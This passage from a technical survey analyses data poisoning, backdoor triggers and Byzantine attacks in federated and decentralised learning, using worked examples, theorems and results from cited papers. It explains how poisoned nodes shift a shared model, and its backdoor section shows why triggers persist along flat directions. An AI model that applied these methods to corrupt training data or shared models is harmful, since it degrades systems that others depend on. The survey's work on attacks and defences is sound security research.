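Suppose node 5 now holds records with input 10 and label −200. Its local minimum is still at −20, but its curvature is 100 while every other node's is 1. The minimiser of the poisoned objective is the mean of the local minimisers, weighted by curvature:

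(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 × 10 + 100 × (−20))/104 ≈ −19.1

Node 5 still has one fifth of the weight in the objective, but the network ends up almost exactly where node 5 would have ended up alone. Node 5's gradient now differs from the honest one by an amount that depends on x, so no single A applies at every x. At the minimiser the difference is about 108, and the distance moved is again one fifth of that.

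Training may not reach this minimum. In the star with Metropolis weights and a step size of 0.1, each round multiplies the nodes' common displacement from the minimum by −1.08, so the models overshoot it by more each round. Training was stable at this step size before the attack. Peng and colleagues restrict their analysis to label poisoning partly for this reason. Their analysis assumes that poisoned losses have limited curvature and bounded gradient differences, and arbitrary data can violate both assumptions.

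### How far a given amount of poison can move the model

An attacker may want the minimum at a particular point x*. The poisoned gradient must then be zero there, which requires

∇f̃_P(x*) = −[(1 − δ)/δ] · ∇F_H(x*)

To hold the five-node network at −2, where the honest gradient is −4.5, node 5 has to supply a gradient of 18, four times as large and in the opposite direction. In the spam example, suppose an attacker wants the log-odds to be zero, so that the filter gives an email a 50% probability of being spam. The honest gradient at that point is −0.4, and a poisoned node can supply at most 0.5. The attacker therefore needs at least 4/9 of the nodes, or five in a network of ten.

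*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) takes the same approach to poisoned records in a single data set. It computes a lower bound on the number of poisoned records needed to produce a chosen target model. With fewer records, some other model always has a lower loss on the combined clean and poisoned data, so minimising that loss cannot produce the target.

How many errors a shift in the parameters causes depends on how many examples lie near the classifier's decision boundary. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, tested this on linear models. They used the strongest known attacks to add crafted records equal to 3% of the clean data, with no defence in place. For support vector machines, the test error rose by less than 4 percentage points on two pairs of MNIST digits, by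 about 9 points on images of dogs and fish, and by more than 30 points on the Enron email collection.

Suya and colleagues argue that a data set resists poisoning if its classes are far apart, if examples within each class vary little, and if the attacker is limited to a narrow range of permitted records. The initial error rate predicted vulnerability poorly. When they removed the 3% of Enron emails nearest the decision boundary, the remaining data were still highly vulnerable. These experiments pooled all the data in one place, but the poisoned model minimised the same kind of objective as in a network, the clean loss plus a small multiple of the loss on poisoned records. δ alone is therefore not enough to predict the drop in accuracy, even for a linear model.

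### A backdoor adds a second task

The attacks so far make the model worse on ordinary inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training inputs and gives them all a label of the attacker's choice. The aim is a model that behaves normally until it meets the trigger. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *DBA-DFL*, write the attacker's goal in a decentralised network as a sum of two parts: accuracy on clean inputs and the chosen label on triggered inputs. If a fraction β of a node's records carry the trigger, and the remaining records are typical of its original data, the local loss becomes

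f̃_j(x) = (1 − β)·f_j(x) + β·t(x)

where t is the average loss on triggered records. With the same β at every poisoned node, the second task has a weight of δβ in the poisoned objective, which may be very small.

A small weight is enough if the clean data say little about how the model should treat the trigger. Suppose that one extra parameter y controls the response to the trigger, that the second task has the loss ½(y − 10)² and a weight of 5%, and that all the clean data together contribute ½hy² with a weight of 95%. The minimum is then at

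y = 0.5/(0.95h + 0.05)

If h = 1, the clean data hold y at 0.5 and the backdoor mostly fails. If h = 0.001, y reaches 9.8, and the loss on clean data rises by less than 0.05. If h = 0, y reaches 10 for any positive weight, and the loss on clean data does not change. In this last case, having fewer poisoned nodes slows the attack but does not change the final value of y.

Large neural networks have many nearly flat directions of this kind. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) notes that poisoned records can force a large training error in some cases, but not if the trigger is small or the network is expressive enough to fit both tasks. The bound δA/μ does little to limit a backdoor, because μ is close to zero in the directions the attacker uses.

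Flat directions also make backdoors persistent. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, studied a server-based network in which malicious devices trained on a mixture of the ordinary task and a shared set of mislabelled examples. The misclassifications lasted for many rounds after the malicious devices left. On Fashion-MNIST, a clothing-image dataset, the honest devices' losses had almost no curvature along the direction in which the attack had moved the model, so honest gradients did not push it back. In the example with h = 0.001 and a step size of 0.1, honest training alone would take about 10,000 rounds to reduce y to roughly a third. In Sun and colleagues' defence, honest devices add noise in the directions where their own curvature is small, which removed most of the effect within five rounds.

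In a network without a server, a backdoor can also weaken with distance from the poisoned node. When Liu and colleagues had one node train on a picture of a shark labelled as a ship, nodes further away learned the false label less well. The researchers attribute this to the updates made by honest nodes in between.

### Networks with many minima

In a deep network, changing a label still adds the difference between two class scores to the loss, but those scores are no longer linear in the parameters, so the change may alter the loss's curvature as well as tilt it. No general formula bounds A here. Peng and colleagues measured A while training small perceptrons on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and found that it stayed bounded under both of their label attacks.

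The first step of the derivation doesn't need convexity. Wherever the poisoned gradient is zero, the honest gradient has length at most δA. Peng and colleagues use this inequality in their proof for decentralised training, so their guarantee for plain averaging limits the size of the honest gradient rather than the distance to a minimiser.

When a loss has more than one valley, a small change in its gradient can move the global minimiser a long way. Suppose ten nodes each have the loss ¼(x² − 1)² − 0.05x, which has one valley near −1 and a slightly deeper one near 1. An attacker then adds the linear term x to one node's loss. The average gradient changes by only 0.1, but this makes the left-hand valley deeper and moves the global minimiser from 1.02 to −1.02. Training that starts in the right-hand valley would stay there and end at 0.97 instead of 1.02. The same poison can therefore have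 a large or a negligible effect, depending on where training begins.

Mao and colleagues consider an intermediate case, in which the objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which means that half the squared length of the gradient is at least μ times the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. Such a function may have many minimisers, but every local minimum is also a global one. If the honest objective has this property, the bound of δ²A²/(2μ) on its excess loss still holds, but the bound on distance does not, because the model may end up near a different, equally good minimiser.

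### What honest nodes can see

In the five-node example with equal weights and a target of −20 at node 5, the network minimises the wrong function even though every node computes its gradient correctly. Training still converges, the nodes' models approach one another, and the average gradient goes to zero, so training looks normal from inside the network.

Local losses can be misleading as well. The table shows each honest node's loss at the three minimisers:

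| Model | Nodes 1 to 3, each | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean minimiser, 4 | 8 | 18 |
| Honest minimiser, 2.5 | 3.125 | 28.125 |
| Poisoned minimiser, −2 | 2 | 72 |

Three of the four honest nodes fit their own data better after the attack than they would have without it. If the honest nodes voted on the three models according to local fit, they would choose the poisoned one. Only node 4's high loss would suggest a problem, and that loss could be attributed to node 4's data, which are unusual.

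A node that knew which others were honest could average only their losses and see the damage. Without that knowledge, it might include node 5's loss, and the poisoned model would then look best because the average that includes node 5 is by definition lowest at −2.

### Poisoned rewards in federated reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and adjusts its policy (the model that chooses its actions) to increase them. Training maximises the objective, so an attack does harm by lowering it. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) studies agents that train a common policy by sending their local versions to a server. The attacker changes the rewards that one agent observes, within a budget ε.

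One poisoned round can provably leave the global objective strictly lower than a clean round would have. This objective is the average over all agents using their true rewards, so it corresponds to the clean objective. The theorem assumes plain averaging, one local step per round, a smooth objective and a single poisoned agent after a history of clean rounds. It also requires B > 0, where B measures whether the false rewards push the policy in a direction that is bad for the agents as a whole. If B were negative, a small change in the rewards would help them.

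The budget ε must be smaller than 2λB/(nL), where λ is the learning rate, n the number of agents and L a bound on the objective's curvature with respect to the rewards. To first order, the poisoned update lowers the objective by λBε/n. Curvature can offset this by up to Lε²/2, which is the smaller amount whenever ε is below the threshold. The factor 1/n is the poisoned agent's share of the average and has the same role as δ in supervised learning. The result also applies to a fully connected network with equal weights, but not to sparse graphs.

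The theorem covers a single round and does not establish where repeated poisoning leads. Ma and colleagues ran experiments of 200 rounds, with 50 local steps in each, on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. One attacker clearly reduced the reward in most of the systems they report. These were the largest systems that the attack could successfully poison, and they had three or four agents, so the attacker made up a third or a quarter of each.

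Reinforcement learning also lacks the fixed data sets that the mixture formula relies on. Each agent collects new data with the current policy. If one agent's false rewards make that policy worse, they also change which situations the honest agents encounter next, even though the honest agents still record accurate data.

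## Attackers who change data and attackers who change messages

In every attack described so far, the poisoned node ran the training software as intended, and only its records, labels or rewards were false. An attacker who also controls the software can falsify the messages that the node sends. Researchers disagree about how much this helps the attacker. Some theorems show that both kinds of attacker can achieve the same results, while other theorems and most experiments show that the one who controls the messages can achieve more.

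### Four threat models

| Threat model | What the attacker changes | Can it adapt during training? | Can it tell neighbours different things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label poisoning | Labels | Usually not | No |
| Data poisoning | Inputs and labels | No | No |
| Manipulated models | The model a node sends | Yes | No |
| Byzantine nodes | Every message | Yes | Yes |

The table runs from the weakest attacker to the strongest. A defence that works against Byzantine nodes therefore works against all four.

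An attacker who relabels every 3 as a 6 doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the network. The label attack that always picks the least probable label uses the current model, but the poisoned node still minimises a fixed function. For general data poisoning, theorists usually assume a well-informed attacker. Boudou and colleagues, for example, assume the attacker knows the distributions behind the honest nodes' data. Their attacker must choose its false data before the first round, as in the model of Mao and colleagues.

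An attacker who manipulates models can choose a new false model in every round. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) consider two levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with partial knowledge sees only the data and models on the devices it controls, while one with full knowledge sees those on every device. Theorists typically assume that Byzantine nodes can see all messages and coordinate the ones they send.

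The last two rows of the table are nearly the same when there is a server, because each participant can send false messages to only one recipient, but they differ on a graph. Suppose all five nodes of our example are neighbours and average with weights of 1/5. Node 5 sends the value 100 to nodes 1 and 2 and −100 to nodes 3 and 4. The two pairs receive identical messages from everyone else, so their models differ by 200/5 = 40 after every round, however long they train. A node with poisoned data sends the same model to everyone, so the honest nodes in this network would agree exactly after each averaging step.

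### Early experiments and what followed

The first comparisons made data poisoning look weak. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) let an attacker control one of ten participants in a server-based system. The attacker's goal was to make the common model classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. Adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the picture to the attacker's data had no effect on the common model. But when the attacker trained on the false label and multiplied the resulting update by ten to cancel the server's averaging, the common model misclassified the picture with high confidence within a few rounds.

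Fang and colleagues then tested three robust aggregation rules with 100 devices, 20 of them compromised. Krum adopts the one model that lies closest to most of the others. The trimmed mean and the median treat each parameter separately and ignore extreme values. For a neural network trained on MNIST digits, the test errors were as follows, with partial knowledge for the manipulated models:

| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Manipulated models |
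|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% |

Flipped labels did more harm on CH-MNIST, a set of tissue images, where they raised the error under the trimmed mean from 17% to 37%. Manipulated models raised it further, to 69%.

Fang and colleagues also tried a stronger form of data poisoning, which searches for the most damaging records. Ten days of computing produced 240 such records, which they added to 6,000 genuine ones. When a logistic model was trained on all the data in one place, the poisoned records raised its error rate from 10% to 16%. In the federated system, the same records raised the error rate by at most two percentage points under any of the robust rules, whereas manipulated models raised it to between 19% and 85%.

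The comparison was uneven because the false records made up only about a sixth of the data on each of the 20 compromised devices, while the other attack replaced the devices' whole models in every round.

Poisoned data proved more dangerous when it was better chosen. Geiping (2020, *Witches' Brew*) altered a small fraction of the images in ImageNet, a large photo collection, so slightly that people would hardly notice. Networks trained from scratch on the altered data misclassified a test image chosen by the attacker. The method selects alterations whose gradients point in the direction the attacker wants. However, the networks were trained on one pooled data set, and the attack was meant to cause a single error rather than make the model useless.

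An attacker who controls messages can adapt and can send gradients that no data would produce. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, separated these two advantages by letting the data poisoner adapt as well. At every step, the poisoner used its knowledge of the current model to search for new images whose gradient was as close as possible to a given malicious one.

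With plain averaging and ordinary gradient descent, false images that made up 1% of each batch made training diverge in three runs out of four. Direct gradient attacks at the same 1% rate reduced the model to guessing. Under Adam, a training method that rescales each step, direct attacks also reduced the model to guessing, but false images only slowed training. With 20% false images, the best accuracy was above 61%, compared with 67% without an attack, but reaching it took 17 to 34 passes through the data instead of four.

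Adaptation therefore explains much of the earlier gap, but not all of it. A small colour image has 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so most gradients do not correspond to any image. The attack also weakened as Bouaziz and colleagues limited the attacker to valid images and then to images close to real ones. An attacker who changes the data at every step also has no fixed local loss, so these experiments do not show what a fixed poisoned data set could do.

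### False gradients that data can reproduce

A node that should send x_i − γ∇f_i(x_i) can send x_i − γg instead, for any vector g, and its neighbours will treat g as its gradient. Suppose that node 5 always reports a gradient of 18. With equal weights and small steps, the network settles where all the gradients sum to zero:

4x − 10 + 18 = 0, so x = −2

In the previous section, node 5 produced the same model with a false target of −20. A constant false gradient adds a linear term to the objective, here 18x, as changed labels do in softmax regression. A node with no data can therefore add a well-defined function to the network's objective. If node 5 instead alternated between long runs of the gradients 18 and −18, the model would swing between −2 and 7, and the network would minimise no single objective. Fixed data could not cause such swings under plain averaging.

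Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, turn this observation into a theorem about personalised federated learning. Each user has a local model θ_i, and a server maintains a common model ρ that connects them. Together they minimise

L_1(θ_1) + … + L_n(θ_n) + λ‖ρ − θ_1‖² + … + λ‖ρ − θ_n‖²

where L_i is the sum, not the average, of the losses on user i's records, and λ controls how strongly each local model and the common model attract each other. In each round, user i reports the gradient of λ‖ρ − θ_i‖² with respect to ρ.

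Fix the other users' data and choose a target for the common model. The theorem states that one attacker can bring the common model to the target with false gradients that converge if and only if false data alone can bring it as close to the target as the attacker likes. This requires three conditions:

- The users' losses are convex and the server's learning rate is constant.
- The penalty connecting the models is the squared distance above, the plain distance or a smoothed version of it.
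- The system offers a local PAC guarantee (for "probably approximately correct"). An honest user who supplies enough records will, with high probability, get a local model close to the one that generated them, whatever the others supply.

Personalised linear and logistic regression meet the third condition under mild assumptions about the inputs. The guarantee is there to protect honest users, but it protects a dishonest one equally well. In outline, the construction has three steps:

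1. Take the value to which the false gradients converge, and find a local model that would exert the same pull on the common model at the target.
2. Label a large number of inputs as that local model would label them.
3. By the PAC guarantee, the system learns a local model close to the intended one, which brings the common model close to the target.

In the five-node example, let λ = ½ and let the honest users have so many records that their local models stay at 0, 0, 0 and 10. To hold the common model at −2, the attacker needs a gradient of 18, which a local model at −20 supplies. With the common model there, a single record of −20 would bring the attacker's local model only to −11, but 100 such records would bring it to −19.8. If L_i were an average, the extra copies would leave the local model at −11. More records would not bring honest users' local models closer to their data either,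 so there would be no PAC guarantee.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the construction on MNIST, with a target model that labels every digit as the next one up. One attacker with 2,000 crafted images imposed this model on ten honest users who together held 60,000 images. Some of the crafted images had pixel values outside the normal range, and an attack restricted to valid images needed many more. When the researchers replaced the squared distance with the plain distance, which limits each user's pull to λ, even the direct gradient attack failed.

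The theorem doesn't cover false gradients that never converge. It also doesn't cover deep networks, where swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the predictions, so the data don't determine a unique model. Nor does it directly cover the usual case of one model for everyone, because the guarantee cannot hold for both of two users who prefer different models.

### Equal worst-case error in training

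Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, compare the two threats when participants do train one model for everyone and the server may use a robust rule. Write f, without a subscript, for the number of misbehaving participants, so that δ = f/n. Success means a low value of the honest objective. The result has two halves:

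- Under data poisoning, no algorithm based on gradients can guarantee an excess loss below the order of (f/n) · ζ²/μ.
- Under Byzantine failures, a particular algorithm achieves that order, plus an error ε that shrinks with more training. Each participant sends a running average of its gradients, and the server combines these with a trimmed mean.

The assumptions are that the losses have limited curvature and that the honest objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with constant μ. It is also assumed that the gradients on an honest node's individual records have variance at most σ², and that the honest nodes' heterogeneity is at most ζ² in the mean-squared measure that He and colleagues use. Fewer than half the participants may misbehave, and for the two halves of the result to match, f/n must be bounded away from 1/2.

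The lower bound comes from false data that could equally well have belonged to honest participants with unusual records, so the honest objective cannot be recovered exactly. Byzantine messages can worsen the worst case by at most a constant factor, though that factor may be large. With one Byzantine participant in five, the upper bound is 12ζ²/μ, or 225 for honest targets of 0, 0, 0 and 10. In contrast, plain averaging with a false target of −20 had an excess loss of only about 10. The theorem shows that the two worst cases grow in the same way, but it does not imply equal damage in any particular system.

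In a second model, each of the remaining participants may also have b false records among its m. The best achievable excess loss is then of the order of

(f/n) · ζ²/μ + (b/m) · σ²/μ

An attacker who can corrupt a tenth of all records could take over a tenth of the participants or spread the false records evenly. Taking over participants does more harm if data vary more between participants than within each one, as when each participant holds images of only one digit. Each honest participant also has to trim the gradients of its own records to achieve the bound.

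### What one changed record can do

These results concern the loss on the training data, or on fresh data drawn at every step. Boudou and colleagues study how models trained repeatedly on fixed data sets perform on new cases. They use algorithmic stability, which compares a model trained on the honest participants' data with one trained after a single honest record is replaced. If the expected difference between the two models' losses on any one example is never more than ε, the algorithm is ε-uniformly stable, and its expected generalisation error is also at most ε. This is because training records differ from new ones only in that the model has trained on them, and in a stable algorithm one record has little influence.

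The analysis focuses on a robust rule called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging. For a model with one parameter, the rule finds the n − f gradients with the smallest variance and averages them. Assume that the losses are convex with limited curvature, and that the gradient on any permitted record has length at most C. After T steps of size γ, ε is of the order of γC²T times

- f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m) in the worst case of data poisoning;
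- at least √(f/(n − 2f)) + 1/((n − f)m) in the worst case of Byzantine failures, if f is at least n/3.

Misbehaviour adds a term of Θ(f/(n − f)) under data poisoning, where the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant. Under Byzantine attacks it adds Ω(√(f/(n − 2f))), and only a lower bound of that order holds throughout the range. Collecting more records per participant shrinks the last term but not the misbehaviour term. With 15 participants, the data poisoning expression equals 0.5 when five misbehave and 0.88 when seven do, while the Byzantine expression equals 1 and 2.65. As f approaches n/2, the data poisoning value never exceeds 1, while the Byzantine value grows roughly with the square root of n.

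Even data poisoning makes a robust rule unstable. In an example with three participants, one of them poisoned, the loss on a record z between −1 and 1 is z·x, so each participant's gradient is the mean of its records. The gradients are 0, −1 and 0.99, and the first belongs to an honest participant with 50 records. The rule averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, and the model moves down by 0.495γ. If one of the 50 records changes from 0 to −1, the first gradient becomes −0.02, which is closer to −1 than to 0.99. The rule then averages −0.02 and −1, and the model moves up by 0.51γ. In general, changing one record can replace at most f of the n − f gradients that the rule averages, and each gradient has length at most C, which is where the ratio f/(n − f) comes from.

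Byzantine participants can do more with the same loss. Suppose five of 15 participants are Byzantine and all send 2, while the ten honest gradients are split equally between 1 and −1. The Byzantine values and the five honest gradients of 1 together have a variance of 0.25, whereas the ten honest gradients have a variance of 1. The rule therefore discards the honest gradients of −1 and returns 1.5, which is larger than any honest gradient. The Byzantine participants also watch the messages. If one honest record changes, they switch to enormous values, which the rule discards, and the remaining honest gradients almost cancel. Changing a single record therefore reduces the model's movement from 1.5γ at every step to almost nothing.

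A poisoned participant with a fixed data set cannot carry out either part of this attack. Its records lie between −1 and 1, so it cannot send a gradient of 2, and it cannot react to a change in someone else's data. More generally, a poisoned gradient still comes from the same kind of loss function as an honest one, and it changes only gradually as the model changes. When the models in two training runs are similar, a poisoned participant sends nearly the same gradient in both, whereas a Byzantine participant can send opposite ones.

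To show that instability can cause real generalisation error, Boudou and colleagues constructed a case in which the two are exactly proportional. When f of the n participants misbehave in this case, the worst Byzantine attack causes, up to a constant, (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)) times as much generalisation error as the worst data poisoning. This factor is 2 when a third of the participants misbehave and more than √n/2 when almost half do.

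They also simulated such a case with 15 participants, one record each, and five training steps. One honest record was 0 or −1 with equal probability, and all the others were fixed. The generalisation error under data poisoning closely followed the theoretical bound, which rises from about 0.03 with one misbehaving participant to 0.31 with seven. The Byzantine participants looked at the first message from the participant with the random record, then sent the most extreme values that the rule would still accept. Their attack caused a larger error than data poisoning for every number of misbehaving participants from one to seven.

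This simulation illustrates a worst case and does not measure how often it occurs in practical models. It is still unknown whether the gap is more than a constant factor when fewer than n/3 participants misbehave. The growth with T also disappears for strongly convex losses, because longer training does not keep adding instability.

### Why both sides can be right

The 2024 result of Farhadkhani and colleagues concerns the optimisation error in the population risk, while the stability result concerns the generalisation error. Optimisation error depends on how far the server's chosen direction can be from the honest mean, and false data can shift that direction about as far as false messages can. Generalisation error depends on how differently two almost identical training runs can end, and here an attacker who reacts to messages has an advantage. This second error does not arise if honest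 participants draw fresh records at every step, as in the main 2024 setting, because they never reuse a record. Hospitals with fixed archives are closer to the setting of Boudou and colleagues.

The results also differ in how much influence poisoned data can have. In the 2022 theorem, each user's loss is a sum over its records, so an attacker can gain influence by adding records. Boudou and colleagues average the loss over each participant's records and cap the gradient of every record at C, so extra copies give the attacker no more influence.

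In the spam filter from the previous section, an attacker who can change only labels can contribute a gradient of at most 0.5 per node, and so needs five of the ten nodes to bring the log-odds to zero. A single Byzantine node could do the same by reporting a gradient of 3.6, which cancels the −0.4 from each of the nine honest nodes. If the task were regression with unbounded targets, one poisoned node would be enough. Designers who can restrict what counts as a valid record therefore have more to gain from distinguishing the two threats than those who must accept any number.

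### What changes on a graph

All of these theorems assume a server. Farhadkhani and colleagues remark that their 2022 setting could extend to fully decentralised learning, but they do not prove the equivalence there. The 2024 lower bound should also hold without a server, since it relies on data sets that nobody can tell apart, whoever does the averaging. Guarantees against Byzantine participants are harder to transfer because a Byzantine node can send each neighbour a different message.

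The relevant share of attackers changes too. If the hub of the five-node star is poisoned, only a fifth of the nodes are poisoned, but half of the models that each leaf averages come from the attacker. A condition such as f < n/2 would have to hold in every honest node's neighbourhood, so the local contamination rate δ_max matters more than δ.

Some attacks are harder on a graph. In the 2022 experiments, the attacker worked out the sum of the other users' gradients from how the shared model changed between rounds. A node in a sparse network sees only its neighbours' models, so it would need colluding nodes elsewhere in the network to learn as much.

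It is unknown whether the stability gap persists on a graph. Each honest node applies the rule to a different set of messages, so one changed record could alter the selection at some nodes but not others. Ye and colleagues analysed the stability of decentralised training with Byzantine nodes, but Boudou and colleagues point out that this analysis does not cover data poisoning and that its definition of robustness leads to looser guarantees.

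Cryptography could restrict attackers who change messages to the weaker attack of changing data. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a participant show, without revealing its data, that its records lie in a permitted range and that its update follows from data it committed to at the start. On a graph, nodes would also have to prove that they had sent every neighbour the same model. A hospital with falsified records could pass all these checks, so the network would still need an aggregation rule that tolerates false data.

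## Which objective can still be recovered

Suppose the five nodes report the targets 0, 0, 0, 10 and −20, and everyone knows that at most one node is poisoned. If node 5 is poisoned, the honest objective has its minimum at 2.5. But node 4 could be the poisoned one, and node 5's −20 could come from a hospital with unusual patients. The honest targets would then be 0, 0, 0 and −20, and the honest objective would have its minimum at −5.

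Poisoned nodes follow the protocol, so whatever the algorithm, every message in the network is the same in both cases, and the honest nodes must give the same answer in both. The correct answers, 2.5 and −5, are 7.5 apart, so any answer is off by at least 3.75 in one of the two cases. Longer training does not help, and neither does randomising the algorithm, because the expected errors in the two cases still add up to at least 7.5.

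The answer −1.25 achieves this limit. In the remaining cases, the honest minimiser is −2.5 if one of nodes 1 to 3 is poisoned and −2 if no node is, and −1.25 is within 3.75 of both. Plain averaging gives −2, which is off by 4.5 if node 5 is poisoned. No method can improve on that worst case by more than 0.75.

The clean objective is harder to recover. Identifying node 5 as poisoned would not be enough, because the clean minimiser depends on node 5's original target, which no longer exists anywhere in the network. Knowing that this target was between 0 and 10 would only narrow the clean minimiser to between 2 and 4.

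### Some honest nodes can lose all influence

Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, proved theorems based on this kind of argument. They consider n nodes that are all neighbours, of which up to f are Byzantine, with n > 3f. Every local loss is a convex, differentiable function of the same single parameter, with a bounded set of minimisers. All honest nodes must output the same value.

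If f is at least 1, no algorithm can minimise the honest average for every choice of losses. Su and Vaidya therefore instead minimise a weighted average of the honest losses, Σ α_i f_i(x), whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. No algorithm can guarantee non-zero weights for more than |N| − f of the |N| honest nodes. Su and Vaidya give algorithms that reach this limit, with a weight of at least 1/(2(|N| − f)) for each of those |N| − f nodes.

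The five-node network shows how an honest node loses its weight. A weighted average of convex losses in one parameter is lowest between the smallest and largest of their minimisers. The output must therefore lie between 0 and 10 if node 5 is poisoned, and between −20 and 0 if node 4 is. Only 0 satisfies both conditions. If node 5 is poisoned, 0 minimises a weighted average of the honest losses only when node 4's weight is zero, which leaves three of the four honest nodes, or |N| − f, with any weight.

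In one of Su and Vaidya's algorithms, every node broadcasts its entire loss function. The nodes then look for a point x where the gradients sum to zero after discarding the f largest positive and the f most negative ones. For the reported targets, this point is 0. Node 4's loss is 50 there and 28.125 at the honest minimiser, and it would be zero if the node had trained alone.

An honest node with unusual data can lose its influence even when nobody attacks. With honest targets of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 and f = 1, the algorithm outputs 0, although the average loss is lowest at 2. If a second node also has a target of 10, as in the original targets of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, the output is 10/3, fairly close to the clean minimiser of 4. Under this algorithm, a rare kind of data affects the model only if more than f nodes hold it. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020)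 describes the same dilemma, in which an outlying message may be an attack the network should ignore or valuable information from a node with specialised data.

### Resilience has a price when nobody attacks

The output of 10/3 is wrong by 2/3 on data that nobody has corrupted. A resilient algorithm cannot avoid some error of this kind. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that if an algorithm always finds the exact minimiser when every node is honest, a single adversary can make all nodes converge to any value it chooses, and nobody can detect it. The theorem assumes that the nodes may hold any convex losses with bounded slopes.

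The adversary pretends to hold a convex loss that cancels everyone else's gradients at the desired point, as in the targeted attacks described earlier. In the five-node network, the other four targets add up to 10, so node 5 can move the minimiser to any point x* by claiming a target of 5x* − 10. To reach 100, it claims 490. Capping the gradient of this loss at a large value bounds its slope without moving the minimum. The algorithm is exact for honest nodes, so it has to return 100, because an honest node could have held the same loss.

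A weaker guarantee is possible if the result need not be exact. In Sundaram and Gharesifard's algorithm, each node ignores its neighbours' most extreme models before averaging. Whatever the adversaries do, the honest nodes' models end up between the smallest and the largest of those nodes' local minimisers, an interval called the convex hull of the minimisers. The guarantee covers one-parameter models and convex losses with bounded slopes. It requires a well-connected graph and step sizes that shrink to zero slowly enough for their sum to be infinite.

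The interval can be so wide that staying inside it doesn't ensure a small error. For honest targets of 0, 0, 0 and 10, the guarantee allows a model at 10, which is 7.5 from the honest minimiser. If node 5 reports a false target of −20, plain averaging ends only 4.5 away. A method that always stays inside the interval may also have a larger worst-case error than one that can leave it. For these five reported targets, −1.25 has the smallest worst-case error, 3.75, but it lies outside the interval if node 5 is poisoned. An answer of 0 is always inside, but it is off by 5 if node 4 is poisoned instead.

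The honest nodes' models may also keep moving within the interval forever. Sundaram and Gharesifard give an example with five nodes that are all neighbours. Three honest nodes have their minimum at 0, a fourth honest node has its minimum at 9, and the fifth node is an adversary. As long as the adversary sends the same value as the first three nodes, those three ignore the fourth node's value as too extreme, and all the honest models move towards 0. When the adversary switches to a value larger than the fourth node's, the first three ignore the adversary instead, so the fourth node influences them again and all the honest models rise. By switching back and forth, the adversary keeps the models moving between two values.

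### How many links the graph needs

A node that ignores some of its neighbours needs enough others to learn from. Sundaram and Gharesifard express this requirement as r-robustness. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside its own group.

They also limit where the adversaries can be. A set of nodes is f-local (F-local in their notation) if every node outside it has at most f neighbours in it. If the Byzantine nodes form an f-local set, their algorithm gives the guarantee above on any graph that is (2f + 1)-robust. Each honest node may ignore up to 2f neighbours, those with the f highest and f lowest values, but on such a graph at least one node's influence still reaches all the others.

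Five nodes that are all neighbours form a 3-robust graph, which is just enough for f = 1. The star is only 1-robust, because if two leaves are treated as separate groups, each has only one neighbour outside its group, the hub. With f = 1, a leaf ignores the hub's model whenever that model differs from its own, so each leaf in effect trains alone.

For adversaries that must send everyone the same message and number at most f in the whole network, Sundaram and Gharesifard give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for agreement, called (f + 1, f + 1)-robustness. For any two separate groups, at least one of the following must hold:

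- Every node in one of the groups has at least f + 1 neighbours outside that group.
- At least f + 1 nodes, counted across both groups, have that many neighbours outside their own group.

Even on a well-connected graph, an f-local set can contain a large share of the network. One of their examples is a 3-robust graph with a core of 3K nodes that are all neighbours, and K outer nodes that each link to three core nodes of their own. Take K = 10, and give the core nodes the target 0 and the outer nodes the target 10. If all 40 nodes are honest, the average loss is lowest at 2.5. But the ten outer nodes form a 1-local set, because each core node has just one neighbour among them, so they could all be adversaries whose false losses are lowest at 10. The only honest minimiser would then be 0. An algorithm that guarantees an output in the convex hull of the honest minimisers therefore has to output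 0 in both cases. The poisoned nodes would make up a quarter of the network (δ = 1/4) but only a thirtieth of any honest node's neighbours (δ_max = 1/30).

If the largest f-local set contains a fraction t of the nodes and two possible targets are a distance D apart, some honest network ends up a distance tD from its minimiser. In a complete graph, t is f/n. In certain random graphs, t shrinks to zero as the network grows. Finding the largest f-local set of an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, so a designer may be unable to compute this bound for a large network.

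Other work measures tolerance by the fraction of Byzantine nodes at which guarantees fail. For fully connected networks, this limit is known to be one third. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) extends this result to sparse graphs, where earlier guarantees for heterogeneous losses weakened as the network grew or became less connected.

### Redundant losses make exact recovery possible

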